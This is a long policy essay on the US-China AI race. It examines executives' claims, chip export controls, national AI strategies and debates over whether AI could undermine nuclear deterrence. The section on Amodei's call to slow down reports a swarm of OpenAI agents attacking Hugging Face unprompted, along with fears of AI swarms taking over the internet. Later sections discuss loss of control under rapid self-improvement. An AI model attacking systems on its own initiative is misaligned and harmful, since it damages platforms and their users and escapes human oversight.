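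Alex Karp, the head of the military software company Palantir, has put the choice more starkly: "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI." He has not explained how a country could own a technology that several countries already have. If he means control of the best military systems, his claim is much like Wang's.

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 essay against regulation that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global dominance" and the West does not. He argued that China would use AI to control its population and would spread its system through the telecoms networks and loans it offers abroad, so American companies should develop and sell AI as fast as they can. This is a contest over whose technology the world adopts, and it could go on for decades. Responsible Statecraft reports Andreessen's remark that policymakers in Washington start out in favour of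 regulating AI, then talk of beating the Chinese once he brings up China.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a narrower claim to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. If America restricted innovations such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He was describing a loss of ground in business and technical skill. In a 2024 letter defending Meta's decision to give its models away, he argued that America could not stay many years ahead by keeping models secret, since China would steal them. He preferred to release them openly and let American companies benefit from using each advance first. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited in The News International, thinks Amodei differs from his peers because Altman and Zuckerberg see the race mainly as an economic one.

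### Opposite conclusions about chips

People who expect AGI to settle the contest want to keep advanced chips from China. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House before joining Anthropic, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly (Chhabra, 2025). At Davos a month later, Amodei compared selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to *Anthropic CEO* (Harvey, 2026). In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and warns of an authoritarian triumph "on the back of American compute".

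David Sacks wanted American technology to make up most of the world's computing power, and said America wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning its chips, software and models. He argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips, because otherwise China would have more reason to build its own. The chipmaker Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sriram Krishnan, Sacks' colleague at the White House, dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Transformer observes that the case for cutting off China's supply of chips starts to break down if the race doesn't end with AGI.

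Both sides can agree that controls delay China for a while and push it to make its own chips. They disagree about how much the delay matters. Suppose controls hold Chinese laboratories back by two years but also lead Chinese chips to match American ones in 2035 instead of 2040. If AGI arrives in 2029 and decides the rivalry, the two-year delay is vital and the progress in chips by 2035 is irrelevant. If there is no decisive moment, America has given up a large market and helped create a stronger competitor. Amodei's argument depends on the first case. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as expecting that tighter measures would widen America's lead over the next three to five years, which he called the period when AI matters most geopolitically.

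Phenomenal World (2025) gives a less flattering explanation for the turn towards exports: American technology firms had reached the limit of what they could earn under the controls and wanted foreign customers. It also argues that the Biden-era restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. If that is right, Sacks's argument was reasonable, even though it was also convenient.

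### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked the whole AI industry to slow down and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that democracies agree on common standards and limits on speed, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

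Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead and be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", as Bauschard quotes him. But he also wrote that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. Graylin estimates that the best Chinese models are only two to three months behind, which would let America slow down by three months at most. Any further delay would require a deal with Beijing or a longer lead. This helps to explain why Amodei, in an essay about caution, also asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

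China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, found it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while openly trying to hold China back. Bauschard, who accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming, when he discusses China, that AI will remain an obedient tool of the state.

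Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, discussed legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei said in early December he would support a pause if it included a verifiable global freeze with China. The two positions are compatible if he thinks such a freeze is very unlikely.

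### Belief and interest

Nearly every account of the race recommends something that would help the person giving it.

| Speaker | What he or his company asked for | What he or his company stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Public funding in 2017; later, faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules | OpenAI needs money, computing power and training data |
| Amodei | Chip controls; since September 2026, slower development | Anthropic competes with Chinese models and leads its American rivals |
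| Aschenbrenner | A trillion-dollar build-out | He founded a fund, reportedly worth over $1.5 billion, that invests in chips, energy and data centres |
| Wang | More military use of AI | Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 |
| Karp | More military use of AI | Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Andreessen | Less regulation | His firm invests in AI companies |
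| Zuckerberg | Light regulation and open models | Meta collects personal data and gave its models away |
| Nvidia | Freedom to export | It sells the chips |

This pattern could reflect sincere belief as well as self-interest. Someone who thinks AGI will determine the course of the century is more likely to found an AGI company, and someone who thinks armies need better software is more likely to sell it to them. Aschenbrenner started his fund after publishing his essay, which suggests that he believed his forecast of enormous spending. But the fund can profit from that spending whichever country comes out ahead, so starting it is weak evidence that he fears for the free world.

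Actions are stronger evidence of what speakers believe when they hurt the speaker's own interests. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned from China, wherever they operate, and Chhabra said no other leading developer had done so. The company gave up customers, though it may have gained goodwill in Washington. Its support for chip controls is weaker evidence, because the controls hold back competitors. Responding to Amodei's essay, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

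The call to slow down is harder to explain as salesmanship, since it invited regulation and Trump publicly rebuffed it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead of its rivals, already did much of the testing he wanted to make compulsory, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". A shared limit on the pace of development would indeed favour whichever company is ahead. But Altman and Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI business at SpaceX, responded favourably even though they had less to gain from preserving the current ranking.

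There is also good evidence that people inside these companies are afraid of AI. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of gambling with people's lives. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon insisted that his colleagues' fear of extinction was not a marketing stunt and the researcher Evan Hubinger agreed, putting the chance above 10 percent within a decade. But their fear of AI doesn't show that they also fear a Chinese victory. The condition about China is the part of Amodei's position that reveals least about him, because a sincere hawk and an executive who wanted a reason to keep building would both attach it.

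Amodei probably believes the prize is immense. He has described the same mechanism since 2024, even as he changed his mind about speed. There is stronger evidence that Altman used the race as a tactic, given the official's account of 2017 and Altman's shift on regulation, though he may well have believed parts of it. Nvidia's wish to sell chips is enough to explain its position, without any theory of world power.

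Officials' beliefs matter more for the rivalry than executives' beliefs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a January 2025 Axios report that Biden's senior officials had been "unusually blunt in private", saying that every move was meant to keep China from getting there first and that nothing else mattered. Officials who brief journalists anonymously know that their words will be published, but they have less reason to perform than a president speaking in public.

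## How national strategy documents describe the stakes

National strategies, though also written for an audience, are better evidence than speeches of how much governments think there is to win. A strategy usually has many authors who must agree on its wording, and budgets and orders often follow from it, whereas a speech may reflect one person's mood or the needs of one occasion. For example, leaders of both parties in Congress appoint the 12 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), and all 12 voted for the 2024 report that called for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

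The language of racing is far more common in American strategies than in Chinese ones, but both countries' strategies contain little about what losing would mean.

### American strategies since 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) warned that within a decade China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI and American forces could lose their technical edge. But it rejected a popular comparison, saying that "the race for AI supremacy is not like the space race to the moon." The report did not treat AI as a single breakthrough, so there was no one moment at which somebody would win. Winning meant staying ahead in research, talent and military use, and at least two generations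 ahead of China in advanced chips.

The commissioners also wrote that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". If those advantages were overwhelming, China could hardly overtake the current leader within ten years. The two statements are consistent only if a lead helps but can be lost, which is much weaker than a winner-take-all claim.

The commission left a good deal of room for cooperation. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the same report, recommends regular high-level talks with China on emerging technologies, both to air concerns and to work together on problems such as climate change. The commission thought America could compete "without ending collaborative AI research", and wanted to separate the two countries' technology only in key sectors. It also proposed seeking commitments from Russia and China that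 only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on that principle in November 2024. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wanted America to race together with its partners towards goals such as new vaccines, but also wrote that "we must win" the strategic competition with China.

The first of 32 recommendations in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a Manhattan Project-like programme to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report recommended letting the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also recommended giving AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the Pentagon's ordering system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to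 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp.

The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equals people does not surpass the sharpest of them, so the definition conflates AGI in the usual sense with something close to superintelligence. The managers of such a programme would have trouble knowing when they had succeeded. The recommendation also doesn't explain what AGI would let America do, or what would happen if China acquired it first.

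The commission has since described the contest in other ways. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the commission's next annual report as predicting that whoever leads in quantum technology "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy. This repeats the old formula about AI, but quantum technology is now the main subject and AI is in parentheses. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) calls AI a contest that will shape the balance of power "for decades", but focuses on its industrial use. It argues that free Chinese models make it cheap to put AI into manufacturing, logistics and robots, giving China an advantage that competitors with better benchmark scores can't easily copy. If so, a country could have the best models and still fall behind. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a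 chapter on China's attempt to control the whole AI supply chain, from chips to finished models.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed the introduction, revived the comparison that NSCAI had rejected, writing that America must win "just like we won the space race". They used "race" six times in two pages. NSCAI's commissioners had used it three times in a longer summary, including twice in the sentence about the Moon.

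The next sentence of the plan makes the more modest claim that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". This is a contest of size with no threshold to cross, and a country with the second-largest ecosystem might get broad benefits too. (An official web page, *AI Action Plan*, describes the benefits as "economic and security" ones.) The plan also identifies large organisations' slow adoption of AI, and not necessarily a lack of good models, as the bottleneck. Someone who thought that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest would have less reason to worry about how quickly hospitals, for example, adopt AI.

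America's AI Action Plan mentions competitors in its introduction but doesn't name any. It later proposes testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan describes losing largely in terms of customers, warning that if America fails to meet foreign demand for its technology, other countries will come to depend on its rivals. It offers cooperation to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance" and would expect them to follow American export controls. The White House also wanted intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects and to compare how quickly America and its adversaries were adopting AI for national security, which suggests that officials weren't sure how far ahead they were.

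Later American documents use the same language for different goals. Donald Trump's executive order of November 2025 on the Genesis Mission described a race for "global technology dominance" and compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But the mission was to use federal data and the national laboratories' computers to build AI tools for scientists, which is quite different from the USCC's plan to acquire AGI. The National Security Strategy that followed listed AI with biotechnology and quantum computing as fields in which American technology and standards should "drive the world forward", a goal closer to winning market share than to military domination.

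The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 draws the most practical conclusions from the idea of an AI race. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't do quite what its users intend. Telling soldiers to accept such risks is stronger evidence that he believed in the race than the word "dominance" in the strategy's heading, although he may have thought the risks were small.

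### Beijing's plans

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called AI a new focus of international competition and called for China to build a "first-mover advantage", an idea that the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) would use four years later. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and reach a world-leading level overall by 2030, when its core AI industry should be worth more than 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion).

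English translations often give China's goal for 2030 as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". But Chinese has no articles, and *zhuyao*, the word translated as "primary", can also mean "major". China might therefore be aiming to be the main centre or one of several, which matters a lot in judging whether the goal is a winner-take-all claim. The drafters may have been happy to leave it vague.

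China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan acknowledges that China still lagged behind developed countries and lacked major original results. It encourages technology sharing between civilian companies and the armed forces, but most of it is about research, industry and public services. It also calls for China to work with other countries on AI law and on common problems such as robot safety. It describes the initiative China could gain but says little about what would happen if America kept it.

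Chinese military documents give a better idea of what Beijing fears. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and that China's forces still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. It listed technological surprise and a growing generational gap in technology among the risks to China's security. This fear of losing resembles NSCAI's, though the white paper covers all of defence and AI is only a small part of it.

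The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025, is mostly about using AI. Officials set a target for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The six areas for action are science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. This focus on adoption is weak evidence against a Chinese race to AGI. Someone who expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world by 2030 would probably not care how many people had smart devices that year, but a government can spread today's AI while preparing for something stronger. The White House plan also promotes adoption.

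China's proposals for global governance use the most cooperative language. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Beijing asserted that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposed forming exclusive blocs and using technological monopolies to hold other countries back. The initiative did not name the United States, but it was clearly aimed at American export controls. In July 2025, three days after the White House published an AI action plan, China released its own, which proposed shared standards and help for poorer countries. Like Chinese leaders' speeches abroad, these proposals serve China's interests, so they reveal less about its beliefs than its domestic targets do.

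| Document | Is there a race? | What counts as winning | The rival | What follows from losing | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | Yes, but unlike the one to the Moon | Staying ahead in many technologies | China | America's technological and military lead disappears | With allies, and with China on some problems |
| USCC, 2024 | Yes | Acquiring AGI | China | Not explained | With allies, on trade and export controls |
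| White House, 2025 | Yes, like the space race | Global dominance and the largest AI ecosystem | Competitors at first, later China | Other countries depend on rivals' technology | Within an American-led alliance |
| New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | International competition | A world-leading level by 2030 | Developed countries in general | Not explained | Yes, on law and shared risks |
| AI+ Initiative, 2025 | Not the main theme | Using AI throughout the economy | None | Not explained | Yes, with AI as an international public good |
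| China's governance proposals, 2023 and 2025 | No | No winner | Unnamed monopolists and blocs | Some countries cannot develop AI freely | Yes, open to all countries |

Most of these documents describe only the benefits of leading. NSCAI's commissioners came closest to estimating the loss from falling behind, and they feared the end of American predominance. A country can lose its predominance and still be rich, well armed and independent. Readers of the other documents have to imagine the loser's fate, and a nervous reader will probably imagine something worse than that.

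### A Chinese term that covers more than AGI

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, includes a passage on *tongyong rengong zhineng*. English translations often give this term as "AGI", and some Chinese researchers use it that way. But *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", as in the Chinese name of General Motors, and the term can also refer to any general-purpose AI, as opposed to a system that does one job such as recognising faces. Chatbots that write, translate and program are already general in this second sense.

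Officials have often used the broader sense. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong* AI and preventing its risks. A month later, Beijing's city government issued 21 measures to promote the technology, covering computing power, training data, large models and uses in fields such as medicine, finance and city management. A city could sensibly support these things to help local companies compete with OpenAI, without believing that superintelligence is near.

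An American official who reads "AGI" in a translation and applies the USCC's definition may therefore see a rival programme to build machines smarter than any human, when the drafters meant ordinary large models. The official could also make the opposite mistake, because an ambiguous term could hide a real attempt at superintelligence. Analysts can learn more from how the Chinese government allocates chips and money than from the word. The Five-Year Plan also covers the whole economy, so a passage on general AI is far from a commitment to a Manhattan Project.

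### Russia, the European Union and South Korea

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in October 2019 and a revised version in February 2024. The original is much more modest than his remark to students about the ruler of the world, because it calls for Russia to join "the group of world leaders" in AI, which could include several countries. According to the strategy, this would make Russia technologically independent and more competitive.

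In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission aimed to make Europe a global leader in AI. It planned at least 13 "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers, and up to five much larger "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission worried about depending on computing infrastructure from outside the EU. Such dependence would leave Europe poorer and with less say over its own affairs, which is a much smaller loss than being ruled by whoever wins the AI race.

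Presidents from both of South Korea's main parties have adopted the goal of making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. Third place would make little sense as a goal in a winner-take-all contest, but it is reasonable for a country that makes many of the memory chips in AI data centres and expects to share in the gains.

### Studies of many strategies

Scholars have compared strategies more systematically, though the best-known studies used documents from before the release of ChatGPT. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach analysed the stories about the future in the AI strategies of the United States, China, France and Germany. They found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, but attached it to quite different national visions. Close reading of this kind can reveal unstated assumptions, but its conclusions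 depend a lot on the readers' judgement, and four countries are a small sample.

In a 2020 article, Samar Fatima, Kevin Desouza and Gregory Dawson analysed 34 national AI plans. They examined how governments intended to use AI in public services and industry, manage data and algorithms, and invest in skills and research. The researchers chose these themes, so the study doesn't measure how often governments describe AI as a race. It does show how much of a typical plan is about ordinary administration.

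Counting words would let researchers compare hundreds of documents, but it can mislead. NSCAI's sentence about the Moon would add two to a count of "race", although the commissioners wrote it to reject a comparison. Counts of "AGI" in translated Chinese documents would depend on the translators' word choices. Researchers would need to read the sentences around each word in the original language and record separately whether the authors expected a finish line, a lasting lead or control over other countries.

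### Where strategies mislead

Governments don't always fund what strategy documents recommend. NSCAI wanted Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators was still urging Congress to work towards that figure. Advisory commissioners can recommend an enormous programme without having to find the money or give up anything else. The USCC's call for a Manhattan Project is therefore weaker evidence of what the government believed than an order for officials to act.

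People who write national strategies may also be trying to frighten their readers into action. Schmidt and Work wrote that the commission had "a duty to convince the leaders in the U.S. government" to pay for winning. Writers with that aim have a reason to choose the more alarming of two plausible estimates. Several commissioners also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because they worked for companies that sell cloud computing and the commission proposed a national cloud computing service for researchers.

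Governments keep some of the most useful evidence secret. The USCC receives classified briefings and can put what it learns from them in a classified annex to its report. China publishes even less about its military plans than the United States does. If a published defence strategy doesn't mention AGI, the government may still be preparing for it.

Governments also change their documents when rivals are reading them. China's industrial plan Made in China 2025, published in 2015, aimed to reduce reliance on foreign technology in ten industries and alarmed officials in Washington. In March 2019, during trade negotiations with the first Trump administration, Premier Li Keqiang left the plan's name out of his annual report to the legislature, where he had mentioned it in earlier years, but the government continued to support the same industries.

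## How large the prize is, in the judgement of specialists

National strategies mostly don't describe what would happen to a country that lost the AI race. Some specialists have tried to work it out, and much of their argument is about nuclear weapons, because a country with excellent drones and a fast-growing economy still can't give orders to one that can destroy its cities. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that nuclear deterrence is a key check on technologically powerful states. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, calls whether deterrence survives a more important question than who develops AGI.

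### The case for a decisive lead

The argument for a decisive prize starts with recursive self-improvement, which could turn a lead of months into one of years. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) predicts that superpowers will race for AI that offers an overwhelming advantage unless they can agree on a way to prevent dangerous systems. If such AI proves feasible, a single superpower could gain unchallengeable global dominance. Some opponents of racing also think the stakes are this high. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states deter each other from building superintelligence, partly because AI could "rupture the balance of power".

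The leader would next put its AI to work on weapons. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a scenario from a paper of the same name by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI, in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class nuclear submarines had first deployed, there would be ways of searching the oceans that nobody had expected until the end of the century. This matters because submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find, and each can carry enough warheads to devastate a country.

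*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains how the leader in AI might disarm a nuclear rival. The leader would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, destroy the missile silos before the rival could fire, and shoot down whatever survived. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that this has always been physically possible but too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI that does most of the engineering could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold.

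The leader could then afford several enormous projects at once. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, and laser satellites would detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow each submarine once a satellite had found it. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would be ready to shoot down any missiles that were still launched. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that this would reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, and so weaken the moral barrier to launching one. The leader might never need to attack, since a credible threat to win almost any war would give it great leverage.

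The plan depends on what each side pays to cancel out the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall in cost, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. But in his example the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, to $100,000, while the rival's missile still costs $1 million.

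Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale examined the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up about 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall two- or threefold, and the rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing. Pimpale thinks much of it could, because component prices also cover engineers' work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

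### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

The political scientist James Fearon thinks deterrence would survive even superintelligence. His essay appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent of America's population but is quite safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons.

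He compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the outcome. He likens conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake. An economic boom driven by AI would make a country stronger but wouldn't help it much in a conflict with another nuclear power.

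To escape the auction, the leading country would need either a strike that destroyed all its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon doubts that any AI could make a leader confident that such a strike would work. Thousands of steps would have to go right almost simultaneously, and nobody can rehearse the operation, so there would be no good data for estimating the chance of success. A defender can also make the task harder with decoys and random movements. If missile submarines became easy to find in the oceans, the defender could move them to inland waters such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't hunt them.

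A country facing a perfect missile shield could deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Fearon asks why states could not smuggle small nuclear devices into a country that fails to keep out huge volumes of drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences couldn't stop.

An attacker would have to destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons, because a few survivors would be enough to deter it. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* argues that a first strike that destroyed 95 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would still leave the attacker facing unacceptable damage. China has about 600 warheads, so 30 would survive such a strike, each able to destroy much of a city.

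Pimpale replies that these countermeasures exist but might come too late. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that the country with better AI could answer each new countermeasure faster than its rival could devise the next. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on an internet forum, draws a comparison with long-range missiles, arguing that nuclear deterrence survived their arrival partly because they developed slowly enough for each side to adapt. According to the post, if the United States had had fully developed missiles in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first.

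But even if a weapon is designed quickly, building it can still be slow. The attacker in Pimpale's scenario has to launch thousands of satellites and interceptors, which its rival can watch from the ground for years. The forum post cites the Trump administration's optimistic estimate of three years to build Golden Dome, its planned missile shield. It also says the United States would need more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to be sure of stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. The rival can use the construction time to hide more weapons and make inflatable decoys, which are much quicker to make than satellites.

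Fearon's position is stronger as long as the rival has good AI of its own. The forum post treats "godlike superintelligence" as a real possibility, but concludes that the United States could "probably not" overcome China's deterrent, because Chinese AI would help China keep adapting. According to the post, Russia is in more danger, since it has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, and might eventually collapse under economic pressure as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or coerce. If this is right, the winner of a race between the United States and China might gain a larger advantage over third countries than over the loser.

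Nuclear weapons also protect some interests better than others. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that a country able to shut down its enemy's military networks while protecting its own could gain a great deal, at least in the short run. A nuclear power could therefore keep its own cities safe and still lose an ally or its standing in Asia, which would be a serious loss but far less severe than being ruled by the winner.

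### Theft, imitation and loss of control

A lead in AI also has to last long enough for the leader to use it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether some level of AI gives its owner power over everyone below it. They suggest that if capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. If so, arriving first matters much less than arriving far ahead, and the rival has several ways to stay close.

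A rival could catch up by stealing the leader's model. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the fifth level can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies generally reach level two or three, and would need far more than a few months to reach four or five. A rival can also use distillation, training its own model on a better model's answers. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first.

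Advocates of racing can reply that AI may soon help companies secure their networks. A thief also needs computers to run a stolen model. If AI systems are doing the research, a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run roughly a tenth as many artificial researchers, and will fall behind again unless it keeps stealing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better security could prevent theft, and don't claim that any of their arguments is conclusive. If theft failed, a desperate rival might still sabotage data centres or attack them with missiles, which would slow the leader at great risk to both sides.

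They respond that very rapid self-improvement, if it happened, might leave nobody in charge. A decisive strategic advantage requires some group of people to control the most powerful AI, and a country that improves its systems very quickly is more likely to lose control of them. This is a good reason to doubt that the winner would collect the prize, but it doesn't show that the prize would be small for a winner that kept control.

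### Slow adoption and Kahl's uneven balance

Armies and companies usually take years to make good use of a new technology. In Fearon's example, an AI has brilliant ideas for drone swarms, but people still have to build the factories, train the soldiers and settle thousands of disputes between departments with different goals. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, assumes that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the history of general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. CNAS adds that AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

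Colin Kahl, a Stanford scholar, expects no overall winner. In his Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026), he argues that competition is splitting into several fields and that success in one does not guarantee success in another. America would keep the best models and sell advanced AI services, while China would spread cheaper, slightly less capable technology globally and put AI into robots and factories. Kahl calls this "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". The writer Dan Wang, in a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute, also rejects the idea of a decisive advantage, though he thinks AI will matter greatly. He warns that China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

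Kahl's forecast seems reasonable while people still do most of the work of applying AI. But if AGI could design robots and run factories, the country with the best models could use them to catch up in the fields where it was weak. An uneven balance could also be uncomfortable, because in a long war between the two countries, China's strength in manufacturing would be worth much more than America's lead in office software.

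Kahl also thought the outcome he described had become more likely because Donald Trump had just allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. American policy has since moved the other way. In a November newsletter, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) reports that Washington and American AI companies had acted that month against smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and distillation.

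### How far China trails

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models differ a lot. In the spring of 2026, Graylin put the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, even though America had tightened its export controls. By late November, Parekh put it at nine months, up from three to six. New American models or restrictions may have widened the gap in between, but the two writers may also be measuring different things. A Chinese model can match an American one at summarising documents but be much worse at running a long research project.

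The difference between these estimates would matter a great deal in a takeoff. If AI progress became ten times faster, a lead of two and a half months would equal about two years of progress at the old pace, and a lead of nine months would equal seven and a half years. A defender would have a much better chance of coping with a two-year gap than with the larger one.

China is further behind in computing power than in models. Kahl wrote that American firms controlled roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 percent. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye 2026), a study of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much electricity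 the computers could use, and estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. They concluded that Horinger had the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

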